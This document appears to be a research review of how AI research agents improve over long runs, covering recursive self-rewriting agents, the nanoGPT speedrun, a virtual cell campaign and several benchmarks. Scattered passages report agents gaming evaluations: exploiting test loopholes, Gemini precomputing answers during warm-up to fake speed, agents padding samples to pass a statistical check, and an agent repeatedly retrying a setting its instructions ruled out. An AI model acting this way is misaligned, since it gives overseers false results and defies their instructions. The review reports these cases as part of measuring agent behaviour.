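Zhang and colleagues ran 15 language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, twice on each of eight tasks. None of the models is current. The tasks were of four kinds, two of each: planning a route between cities, writing instructions for another language model, finding an equation that fits data, and writing a rule for packing items into bins. In each of a run's 30 generations, the search program gave the model a few of the best solutions so far and prompted it for about ten new ones. This produced roughly 72,000 candidates.

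The team then asked what distinguished the models that ended high. They measured starting ability as the best of 12 attempts to solve the task without any search. The rate of new bests was the fraction of generations that beat all earlier ones. Novelty was the distance between a new solution and the most similar earlier one. They fitted equations of this form to 119 combinations of model and task:

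final score = a × (rate of new bests) + b × (starting ability) + a constant for each task

All the quantities are in standard deviations, so the coefficients a and b can be compared directly.

| Predictors in the equation | Coefficient | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of new bests | 0.445 | 19.8% |
| Starting ability | 0.322 | 10.3% |
| Both together | 0.389 and 0.226 | 24.6% |
| Average novelty | −0.027 | 0.1% |

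A model whose rate of new bests was one standard deviation higher ended, on average, 0.445 standard deviations higher. When the equation includes both this rate and starting ability, the coefficient for starting ability falls by almost a third and is no longer statistically significant. This suggests that models with higher starting ability do well partly because they improve more often.

Two Mistral models show the pattern. On the route-planning tasks, Mistral 7B scored 18.5 without search and the larger Mistral 24B scored 11.6. After 30 generations, the smaller model had reached 46.9 and the larger one 75.0. Mistral 24B also had the best average final score over all the tasks, although it ranked seventh in starting ability.

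Novelty had almost no relationship with the final score. But in a generation-by-generation analysis, unusual solutions made a new best more likely when the generation as a whole stayed within a small region, though not when its solutions were already scattered.

#### How much the count can prove

The rate of new bests is partly tied to the final score by arithmetic. On a given task, every model starts from the same best solution, and its total gain equals the number of generations that improved times the average gain in those generations. A model with more improvements must end higher unless its average gain is smaller. Even so, the rate explains only a fifth of the variation. Some of the rest presumably comes from differences in step size, which the rate doesn't measure. The regression links frequent improvement to higher final scores, but it doesn't test whether a run with one dominant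 step ends lower than a run with the same number of even steps.

Zhang and colleagues also use a less circular measure, the local refinement rate, which is how often a new solution beats the ones the model was shown, whether or not it sets a new best. When they added this rate to an equation that already contained starting ability and edit size, the variation explained rose from 20 to 37 percent. Larger edits were associated with worse results in the original equation, but not after the rate was added. Large edits apparently hurt mainly because they fail more often. The measure is still partly circular, because the solutions shown to the model come from the top fifth of the population, and beating them is often close to setting a new best.

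The team also ran an experiment that paired two models with similar starting ability, one that refined solutions well and one that refined them badly, and let the bad refiner write a growing fraction of the new solutions. On a 60-city route, Mistral 7B took over part of the work of Mistral 24B, and the more it contributed, the worse the final result was. The same happened on a packing task, but the effect was weaker and less consistent on instructions for summarizing dialogues. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the team acknowledges that swapping the model changes more than its rate of refinement.

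Varying the randomness of one model's output partly avoids that problem. Across eight randomness settings on the route task, the two models tested tended to end higher at settings where they refined more often, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.92. On the equation task the correlations were 0.49 and 0.32, too weak to rule out chance with so few settings. Mistral 7B, which refined poorly on routes, had the highest final score of all 15 models on equations. Steady refinement may matter less when a model can write down a good formula early.

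### Seven rewrites of a research agent

Thirty generations is a short search, and new bests became rarer as these searches went on. *AIDE²*, the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran for eight days on a problem closer to AI research. In its outer loop, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the code of a second research agent. In its inner loop, the rewritten agent uses the cheaper model Gemini 3 Flash to work on tasks in machine learning, combinatorial puzzles and agent design.

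Every version of the inner agent gets the same budget, so a rewrite can't win by using a larger one. The inner agent sees one score while it works, but the outer loop grades its finished solutions on private data. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its average private grade is higher. About a quarter of the rewrites that were graded and rejected had a better visible score than the current version.

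The main run accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The other two runs accepted two and four, for an average of 4.3 across the three. Blind search would average 4.2 new bests in the same number of tries, and about one run in nine would find seven or more. Because 4.2 is a high estimate for a search that starts from a working program, the system may well have done better than chance, but the number of steps doesn't prove it. The paper doesn't give the final grades of the other two runs, so it's unclear whether the run with seven steps ended higher than the run with two.

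The paper plots the seven steps but doesn't list their sizes. It does list each rejected rewrite's grade and how far that fell short of the best version, which puts the best version at about 0.706, 0.744 and 0.754 at different times. These figures come from all three runs together. If the main run passed through all three levels, its largest possible step was from 0.706 to 0.744, and its largest step made up between 17 and 51 percent of the gain. If the gain were split at random into seven steps, the largest would average 37 percent of it and would exceed 56 percent in one run in 20. So if the main run did pass through those levels, no step was unusually large, but the range is too wide to show that the gains were unusually even.

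#### Whether the gains carried over

Private grades still guided the search, so luck could have inflated them. Weco AI, the company behind the study, therefore tested three versions of the agent on four benchmarks not used in the run: the original, the version after five accepted rewrites (proposal 47) and the final version (proposal 85). It also tested the human-built agent it had developed over two years.

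| Benchmark | Original | After five rewrites | After seven | Built by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four benchmarks, so the improvement over the whole run was real, but most of it came by proposal 47. The last two rewrites clearly helped only in the programming contests, where they accounted for 30 percent of the gain. On the other three benchmarks, the differences between the two later versions are within the margin of error.

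The late rewrites may have had a benefit that the grade didn't measure. In a separate test, the agents sped up small pieces of GPU code, which the team then inserted into real training programs. With the original agent, 55 percent of the apparent speedups shrank by more than half in those programs or crashed them. That figure was 39 percent after five rewrites and 32 percent after seven. The test had 38 cases, so the drop from 39 to 32 percent amounts to about three cases.

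The weather benchmark shows how sustained gains in an agent can help it make a large discovery more reliably. Both later versions of the agent found nearly the same changes to the forecasting program in all three of their attempts. The original agent and the human-built one each found comparable changes in at most one of three attempts, and their other results varied widely. The accepted rewrites had changed how the agent searched. The final agent chose among five styles of solution and regularly took its best program in a new direction, whereas the original always edited its best program. The final agent also read a short summary of its past work, which by the end of a run made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter than the original agent's.

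Accepted rewrites also contained some parts that had no effect. One added a rule that penalized suspiciously high scores, but when the team replayed it over the held-out runs, the rule never changed which program the agent chose. An accepted step is therefore evidence that the rewrite worked as a whole, but weak evidence that any particular part helped.

The team then started six more runs of 50 proposals from the version at proposal 47. That version drove the outer loop in three of them, and the human-built agent did in the other three. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one, close to the 0.778 that the first run had reached by continuing from the same point. Further gains on the selection tasks were therefore repeatable. The comparison didn't show that the improved agent was better at improving agents, which accelerating progress would require,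 but three runs per agent may be too few to detect a modest difference.

### What a second day, and an eighth, added

A longer series of runs on one problem shows more clearly how progress slows. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described 153 runs by 18 models on the version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and started from a script that needs 3,290 steps to reach the target loss. Human contestants had an open record claim of 2,600 steps.

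Claude Fable 5 did best. Its leading run reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days, which closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record. The first day saved 280 steps, and the following 7.7 days saved 284. Progress slowed to about 37 steps a day, but stopping after the first day would have missed half of the total gain.

These three figures also put an upper limit on the largest improvement's share of the total gain. Each improvement came either before or after the 24-hour mark, so the largest saved at most 284 of the 564 steps, or 50 percent. Its share could be much smaller. The table gives the corresponding limit for the best runs of six other models.

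| Model | After 24 hours | Final | Days | Gain after the first day | Largest step is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 34% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 54% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 | 18% | 82% |
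| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 8% | 92% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had runs of similar length. After a day, Sol Pro had saved 80 more steps than Opus 4.8. It then saved only 42 more, while Opus 4.8 saved another 162 and finished 40 steps ahead. A ranking after one day would have put these two in the wrong order, although Fable 5 and Opus 5 led both then and at the end.

#### How a record counts

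The steps in these curves are unlikely to be luck. To claim a record, an agent has to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds, and a program the agent can't change checks the average loss. The target is 3.28, but the average must be below 3.27859. With that margin, a recipe that only just reaches the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand claims. Prime Intellect introduced these rules after agents in earlier experiments used extra samples to get past a statistical test.

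An improvement too small to pass this test by itself appears in the curve only after the agent combines it with others, so a single record may contain several useful changes.

Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one. At that point, two runs of the same model with the same software typically differed by 54 steps. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of three would be about 40 steps ahead of the average, so a typical first day for Fable 5 may have ended nearer 3,050 than 3,010. Choosing the best run after a day makes the early gain look larger than usual, but it can't inflate the later gain. It also leaves unknown whether a run with a poor first day could have recovered.

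Promising runs received more time, so the final scores alone would exaggerate the gaps between models. Prime Intellect compared the models at equal numbers of hours, experiments and words written. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on every measure.

#### Habits of the best runs

Almost all the models found similar ideas, such as limiting the size of weight updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect concluded that the difference was in how the models tested these ideas and used the results.

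In the best runs, the models took a failed experiment as evidence about the current recipe only, and retried old failures when the recipe changed. Opus 5 retuned the optimizer setting β2 under a new recipe and set a new record. When Fable 5 ran out of gains from single changes, it began testing pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together. One retest late in a run saved 31 steps, a small part of a gain of several hundred, but a model that discarded every failure would have missed it.

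After adding a successful change, the strong models also retested each part of the recipe and dropped whatever had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record because a new way of normalizing updates had made them useless.

Agents with these habits also tended to measure results well. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise between seeds. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42, it also found that repeating the same recipe on the same seed gives slightly different losses. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on one shared seed lets an agent detect a smaller improvement with the same compute. The strong models tested borderline results on three seeds and ran all eight only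 when they estimated that a record was likely.

Successful runs followed these procedures, but their models were also more capable in other ways. Having a weaker model follow the same procedures would show how much they contribute. The runs do show that progress can continue for days without a new kind of idea. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

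### A month on one contest

The longest run had the most human help. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (November 2026) follows a team of agents for 34 days in the Virtual Cell Challenge. Contestants see only untreated examples of certain types of human cell and predict how those cells respond when experimenters suppress each of 300 genes. The official grader accepts only two entries a day, so the agents ran their 4,550 experiments on a local test that imitated it.

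According to the paper's full list of official scores, the campaign kept improving, and its score rose from 0.1081 at the first simple baseline to 0.2344 in 21 steps. Blind search through 4,550 candidates would average about eight steps. The largest step made up 35 percent of the gain and the top two made up 55 percent, and the effective number of steps was 5.4. The gain was more concentrated than chance would predict. If it had been divided at random among 21 steps, the largest would have averaged 17 percent and exceeded 35 percent in only about one run in 300.

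Most of that concentration came early. By day 9, the score had made 56 percent of its total rise. The largest of the remaining 18 steps made up 21 percent of the rest of the rise, close to the 19 percent expected by chance. From day 21 on, the median step was 0.0013. The last four steps together added about 0.002, and each was about as large as the variation between random seeds, so some may not be real improvements. Each hundredth of a point also cost more, rising from about 170 dollars up to day 9 to about 1,080 dollars afterwards.

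#### Repairs to the test

The five largest steps accounted for three quarters of the gain. Each followed a change in how the agents worked or in what they could measure.

| Day | Gain | Share of total | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0242 | 19% | The team switched to a new search program with eight parallel agents |
| 9 | 0.0448 | 35% | The local test began to register errors in the size of a response |
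| 16 | 0.0115 | 9% | The system read the official grader's public code |
| 18 | 0.0068 | 5% | The system matched the local test's data to the noise level of the contest data |
| 22 | 0.0076 | 6% | An update let the agents work without waiting for one another |

The repair before day 9 is the clearest example. The official score is the average of six measures, one of which is zero whenever the error in the predicted responses exceeds a threshold. Every early entry exceeded the threshold and scored zero on it, so this measure could not guide the search toward better predictions. The researcher noticed that the measure had never moved and asked the system to lower the error. The system then made the raw error a separate goal, so the agents could see progress before the official measure changed.

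On day 8 they submitted a model of response size that scored below their best entry but was the first to earn credit on the neglected measure. They combined it with two other components, and the combination produced the largest gain the next day. A rule that discarded every entry scoring below the current best would have discarded this model, which was a main part of that gain.

The repair explains only part of the step. In the official scores, the neglected measure contributed about 0.019 of the 0.045 gained. Another 0.019 came from a measure of whether each prediction resembles the right gene's response more than other genes' responses. That measure had already been improving. Much of the step's size therefore comes from the agents releasing several improvements in one submission.

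On day 16, after reading the grader's code, the system enlarged the part of each prediction that was specific to one gene. The official score rose by 0.0115, but the local test score fell by 0.010. The system then looked for the cause of this disagreement and found that the cells in its local test had been measured much more thoroughly than those in the contest, about 54,000 molecules per cell compared with 20,000. It repaired the test by randomly discarding measurements until the two matched. The day-16 gain came before this repair and so can't have resulted from it, though later gains may have. Over the campaign, the correlation between local and official scores rose from 0.24 for the first version of the test to 0.88 for the repaired one.

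#### The person's part

The researcher sent 302 messages, of which 178 steered the work, with a median length of ten words. Reading the official results critically helped more than suggesting methods. The remark about the neglected measure led to the largest gain, whereas a technique the researcher proposed on day 28 passed the local tests but then lowered the official score. The agents followed simpler rules after hearing them once, but the researcher had to keep asking them to use idle processors and to continue exploring after a success.

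The agents could make progress alone for about a day. In their longest stretch without human input, 21 hours, they ran 259 evaluations and combined four refinements into the entry that set the day-18 record. The month as a whole can't show how long they would have kept improving without a person to notice what they had missed.

The final entry held up on new data. It scored 0.2199 on three cell types that nobody could test against during the campaign, about 94 percent of its earlier score. It ranked 102nd of 807 teams there, after ranking 123rd of 1,458 on the earlier leaderboard. The winning team's earlier score was 0.4720, twice the entry's own. All 40 new entries that the agents made after their baseline descended from a single design, and the much larger models they tried never replaced it.

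## Why do agents so often fail to build on a first success?

Agents stall after a first success because they stop too early, repeat one kind of edit, forget what has already failed, or discard changes that would have helped later. All of these produce an early jump followed by a long plateau. This pattern looks as if progress depended on a rare insight, even when it plateaued because the agent searched poorly.

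### Attempts after the peak

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can improve a language model by writing its training data. In each attempt, the agent submits training examples, the system trains a fresh copy of the same model on them, and the agent sees the score. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each worked on six benchmarks. Each of the 24 runs was limited to 16 hours and $500.

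In 14 runs a later attempt beat the first, and in the other ten the first remained the best. Twenty-three runs continued after reaching their best score, and 18 of them ended on a lower score and five on an equal one. None could have ended higher, because a run's best score is by definition its highest.

Half of the 24 runs had at most four scored attempts, and the other half had five to 15. If the attempts had come in random order, the first would have been the best in roughly four to eight runs, and so would the last. The first was actually the best in ten, and the last was the best or tied for best in six. Ties make the comparison less precise, and each agent had only one run per benchmark, but there is no sign in these counts that feedback made later attempts better than earlier ones.

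The agents could submit an earlier attempt instead of their last one. On the three benchmarks where Meng and colleagues checked this, all 12 runs submitted a version with the best score they had reached, so the later attempts mainly wasted money. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the agents spent between $24 and $97 after their best attempt.

But stopping at a plateau can mean missing a large gain. On AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, the model trained on data from Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15 percent for eight scored attempts, although the untrained model scored 30 percent. Then the score jumped to 55 percent, and the run peaked at 55.8. Measured from the untrained model's score, that jump made up 97 percent of the run's gain.

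A series of gains can also consist of an agent repairing its own damage. In a side experiment, Kimi K2.6 wrote data to further train its own model, and the score rose from 8 to 22 percent over several attempts, still below the unmodified model's 33 percent. The best attempt was a training run that the agent had designed to change almost nothing.

### Stopping too early

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that persistence predicts an agent's final score better than the quality of its first attempt does. It tested 17 models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program or training a small model, with time limits of two to twelve hours. Each task starts from a working but deliberately inefficient program.

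In one task, the agent had to speed up an attention calculation that took 750 milliseconds. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 got it down to 18 milliseconds by measuring and editing 44 times in about 40 minutes. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 stalled between 50 and 80 milliseconds. Grok 4.20 ran the test once and stopped soon afterwards.

Models that took more steps and more time scored higher. Persistence may have raised their scores, but a model that keeps finding improvements also has more reason to continue. Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by running four of the models in a different agent program, with instructions not to submit the first working version. Compared with their scores in the benchmark's standard program, MiMo-V2.5 gained 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 0.13, while GPT-5.4 lost 0.03. But the program changed along with the instructions,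 so the test doesn't isolate the effect of persistence.

Some agents failed in the opposite way, by never submitting anything. Xu and colleagues inspected all 302 zero-scoring runs by the 11 main models and found that several models often ran out of time before making a final submission. On the graphics-processor tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took fewer than ten actions in nine of its 12 runs because it spent the time on long chains of reasoning. This left it few chances to measure and revise its work, which an agent must do to benefit from a long run.

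### Early gain, later gain and luck

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, used the same 36 tasks to find out where runs make or lose progress. They ran seven models three times on each task, for a total of 756 runs. Xu and colleagues had not tested five of these models. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in their average score but by only 0.122 in their best of three. Weaker models can often reach a competitive solution, but they do so less reliably. Some of the narrowing is automatic, because taking the best of three helps a model with erratic results more than one with steady results.

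Two of their measures separate early gains from later ones. Early capture is the score of the first evaluated version divided by the best score of the run. Later headroom capture is the run's improvement over that first version divided by the gap between the first version's score and the maximum score of 1. If the first version scores 0.4 and the best scores 0.7, early capture is 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent, and later headroom capture is 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent.

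| Model | Early capture | Later headroom capture | Evaluated versions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.4% | 53.0% | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.3% | 50.8% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 46.9% | 10.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.5% | 34.1% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.0% | 33.1% | 4.9 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 58.4% | 28.7% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7% | 16.5% | 2.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest early capture and the lowest later capture. GPT-5.5 had the lowest early capture, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest later capture. The three models that tested at least ten versions per run achieved about half of the remaining possible improvement, while the others achieved about a third or less.

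Early capture also gives a lower bound on the largest step's share of the total gain. A score of zero on these tasks means no improvement on the starting program, so early capture is the first step's share. The largest step can't be smaller than the first, so its share averaged at least 45 percent for every model and at least 84 percent for Gemini. The weak starting programs inflate these figures, and so does the work agents do between evaluations. Gemini's agent compiled its code about 7.5 times for each version that counted, so one step could contain a lot of refinement.

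Agents rarely lost the gains they had made, but more often failed to build on them. Six of the seven models kept between 93 and 99 percent of their best score in the final submission, and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 80 percent.

The early gains seldom came from new ideas, either. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 classify the best of three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and then checked by hand every solution it had labelled a novel approach. Only three kept the label. One, by Kimi K2.7 Code, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture moved. The largest group, with 111 solutions, stacked several known optimizations, and 16 solutions exploited loopholes in the tests. The manual check did not look for novel approaches among the other solutions, so three may be an undercount.

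### One success in fifteen

Published research is harder to improve on than a deliberately slow program. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers recognized at major conferences in 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked an agent to beat the older methods that remained. The agent used GPT-5, which is now well behind the leading models, and each run was limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use. The agent beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs.

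That run also beat the withheld method, from a paper on explaining a model's predictions about time series, but on only one of the two main measures. It scored 0.589 against 0.463 on that measure and 0.525 against 0.602 on the other. Averaging the ratios of its scores to the withheld method's puts it 7 percent ahead.

To find out what was holding the agent back, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. In another test, they told the agent the core idea of the withheld method. On two tasks it built a working version that still scored below the older methods. On a third, the component that was supposed to generate training data never produced any, and the agent didn't notice. Implementing ideas was therefore at least as much of an obstacle as coming up with them.

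The newer agents in the same study, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, were also unreliable, and none of their results reached the published methods' scores. Current models can work productively for much longer. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each spent 66 hours in a keep-or-discard loop, improving a program that finds stable arrangements of atoms. Both produced faster algorithms, even though they started from the most efficient open-source program the researchers had compared. But one run per model is not enough to estimate a success rate, and speeding up an existing program is a narrower task than inventing a method.

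### The same edit again

An agent may keep working but propose almost the same thing each time. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes three 30-iteration runs of a plain keep-or-discard loop. In all three, the agent's second experiment improved the score by about 0.008 and its third by about 0.002. It then kept proposing those two changes, with up to 22 rejections in a row. The larger step made up about 80 percent of the gain, mainly because the agent had stopped trying anything else.

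An agent can also repeat itself while its score keeps improving. In one task in *Beneath the Diff* (2026), the agent made a broad mix of edits in the first 50 or so iterations. By iteration 200, 74 percent of the accepted edits changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's settings. Many were tiny, such as a warm-up of 220 steps instead of 200. They lowered the loss that guided the loop, which would look like sustained gains on a plot, but they did not improve the model on two outside tests.

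Searches tend to stay with whatever worked first. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) compared three systems that redesign agents for tasks such as navigation. One, ADAS, made the same kind of edit in 60 percent of its attempts and got exactly the same score in six iterations. A system that recorded which kinds of edit it had already tried used its most common kind in 38 percent of attempts. Garikaparthi and colleagues found the same narrowness across more than 20 runs on one task, in which the agent gave its methods different names but always combined the same two standard techniques.

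Agents also become worse at choosing what to test. *Rehearse* (2026) measured how well an agent could judge, before running an experiment, whether a code change would help. The agent's judgment got worse as accepted changes accumulated, because each new change had to work with more earlier ones. Late plateaus therefore occur both because fewer useful changes remain and because the agent is less able to recognize them. *Rehearse* addresses this by having the agent propose several changes, compare them and run only the most promising.

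### Changes that help only together

The rule that accepts only immediate improvements can block progress even when the agent has the right ideas. Suppose a training script scores 50 points, and the agent considers a larger network and a halved learning rate:

| | Original learning rate | Halved learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 50 | 49 |
| Large network | 48 | 56 |

The large network does worse at the original learning rate because its training becomes unstable, and the small network does worse at the halved rate because it learns too slowly. An agent that tests one change at a time scores 48 with the first and 49 with the second, so it reverts both and misses the six-point improvement they would produce together.

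Testing every pair of rejected changes would find the combination, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty rejected changes make 190 pairs, which would take almost 16 hours to test at twelve experiments an hour. They also make 1,140 groups of three, which would take four days. The agent therefore has to either guess which changes belong together, as Claude Fable 5 did in its longest nanoGPT run, or keep a slightly worse version as a side branch for a few more experiments. If it finds the pair, the curve rises by six points in a single step, so the acceptance rule can produce both a long plateau and the large jump that ends it.

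Even so, Zou and colleagues found that their greedy hill-climber, which follows this simple rule, did about as well overall as an agent that explores a tree of alternatives, and both did much better than four other agents. The greedy agent tended to do better on tasks where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were scarce. Results from an agent that switched between the two approaches supported this explanation. Blocked pairs probably matter most late in a run, when few single changes still help.

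### A reviewer and a critic at Amazon

The largest reported gains from a remedy come from a twelve-week production campaign in which Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran research loops on Amazon's book recommendations, described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*. In the more expensive of their two systems, each experiment took between 9 and 19 hours. The score, Recall@6, measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books the system ranks as most similar to an earlier purchase.

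| Setup | Best score | Relative to hand-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned by engineers | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| One agent, changing settings only | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| One agent, rewriting the code | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| With a reviewing agent | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| With a reviewing agent and a critic | 6.90% | 1.82× |

The reviewing agent reads and repairs each script before it runs. On its first use, it fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight processors idle for more than ten hours. The critic intervenes only when the best score has risen by less than 8 percent over five experiments, and it suggests a different direction instead of a specific edit. Chandran and colleagues found that a three-experiment window triggered the critic too often and an eight-experiment window wasted computation.

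The research agent spent several experiments recombining compressed data about the books. The critic then told it that the problem lay in the inputs, and that it should describe each book by what customers bought alongside it. The score rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent in three experiments. This was the largest improvement the team attributes to one piece of advice, and it made up 16 percent of the campaign's total gain over the hand-tuned system.

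The campaign was not a controlled comparison, because the team added the agents one after another to a search already under way. Later setups therefore also benefited from earlier discoveries, as Chandran and colleagues acknowledge. The final score also comes from the best of 11 test dates, and the average over those dates was 6.18 percent, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned score.

Their second system, which groups similar books, had no critic. Its agent almost doubled the score by itself, from 0.348 to 0.691, but reached its best result of 0.735 only after a person changed the kind of data it used. This is consistent with the idea that agents need outside prompting to change direction, though it doesn't show that an automated critic would have provided it.

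### Agents that revise their search rules

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change how it searches. It starts as an ordinary evolutionary search that rewrites its best programs. Between batches of candidates, the agent studies the record of the search so far and may change how it chooses programs to develop, which ones it keeps, what it tells its helpers and how it diagnoses failures.

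On ten programming contests, Organon's final programs scored 20.5 percent higher on average than those of EvoX, the strongest competing search system. EvoX revises only some of its own search rules. Both systems used the same language model and at most 100 candidates per task. This is a controlled comparison of whole systems, but it doesn't account for the extra computation Organon uses to analyse its search. EvoX did better on two of three mathematical problems.

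Some plateaus ended when the agent changed what it saved from earlier attempts. In a contest about rearranging stacks of boxes, the agent found that large redesigns had succeeded only when they started from short programs. Its rule of keeping the top scorers had deleted all of those, so it began to preserve the best short one. This resembles the problem of paired changes, since a lower-scoring program can be the better starting point. In a problem about packing circles into a square, 17 attempts brought almost no progress until the agent stored its best arrangement as numbers that its helpers could reuse.

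Ahmed and colleagues report that on 14 of 21 tasks, at least 70 percent of the gain came after the first revision. But they did not isolate the effect of any single revision, and the first one typically came after four of the 100 attempts, when most of the search was still to come.

Other studies compared setups with and without such changes. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, an outer loop that told the agent to leave exhausted settings alone made it try more settings, but the gains were about the same size. Letting the outer loop write new search mechanisms allowed the agent to search in new directions. However, in one repeat without the outer loop's guidance, the new code failed to load and the agent never found the useful change to the batch size.

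Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the instructions and automatic checks around LongCat 2.0 over four rounds, using three tasks. The resulting rules require the agent to find out what the test rewards, attempt a larger change when progress stops, and restore its best version before finishing. Average scores rose by 0.12 on those three tasks, by 0.06 on other tasks of the same family, and by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used the rules. Scores on unrelated tasks showed no clear gain. In one run, the plateau check prompted the agent to switch from Python to C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

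### Memory within and between runs

Writing down failures only partly prevents agents from repeating them. At Amazon, an agent's instructions said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) had failed and should not be tried again. The agent tried it at least six more times across several runs, reasoning that the circumstances had changed.

Li and colleagues tested the value of memory directly. Around the middle of a run, they made a copy in which the agent kept its current program but lost its notes, conversation history and code comments. They then compared the next version of the program from each branch on 32 tasks. Six of the seven models did better on average with their memory intact, by between 0.036 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 0.145 (LongCat 2.0). Kimi K2.7 Code did slightly worse with its memory. In some runs, the memory contained a mistaken conclusion or kept the agent on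 an approach that had stopped producing improvements.

Lessons helped less reliably on new tasks. Each model wrote a short list of lessons from one solved task and then used it on other tasks of the same kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.093 higher on average, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.017 lower. The measured gains are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose tasks where the original runs had left room for improvement and then used those same runs as the comparison. New runs on these tasks would tend to score a little higher even without lessons.

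Some lessons were harmful. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a trick that stores earlier results for reuse, on a task where the inputs hardly ever repeated. Gemini had learned to exploit the test by computing the answer during the warm-up and returning the stored result during the timed run. Its best score on that task rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster.

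## Has human research been more even?

Human researchers get stuck too, and most of their ideas fail. The best record for comparing them with research agents is the nanoGPT speedrun, in which people have spent more than two years improving one training program and publishing each new best time. Over the first 91 records, the largest step made up about a tenth of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. In October 2026, one contestant cut the time by 83 percent, and that step now makes up 30 percent of the total improvement on the same scale.

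### The speedrun up to March 2026

Contestants try to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 graphics processors. They must repeat the training enough times to show that luck alone would produce the result less than 1 percent of the time. In April 2026, METR analysed the 77 records set by 36 contributors. Those records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

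The first record is the baseline, so there are 76 steps. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) gives the times of the first 21 records, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) gives the later ones. The table shows the five largest steps on a logarithmic scale, with the last 56 steps combined in one row.

| Record | Time in minutes | Share of minutes saved | Share on a logarithmic scale |
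|---|---|---|---|
| 2: tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings | 45 → 31.4 | 31% | 10% |
| 3: Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 15% | 7% |
| 5: four changes to the network | 22.3 → 15.2 | 16% | 11% |
| 9: extra connections and other changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 6% | 8% |
| 12: FlexAttention library | 7.2 → 5.03 | 5% | 10% |
| 22 to 77 together | 3.01 → 1.43 | 4% | 22% |

Record 2 saved the most minutes because the time to beat was still 45 minutes. On the logarithmic scale, which suits speedups better, record 5 is the largest step, with 11 percent of the total improvement.

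That is still more than chance would give. If the gain were split at random among 76 steps, the largest step would average 6.5 percent of it and exceed 11 percent in only about one series in 90. The effective number of steps is about 18, roughly half what a random split would produce.

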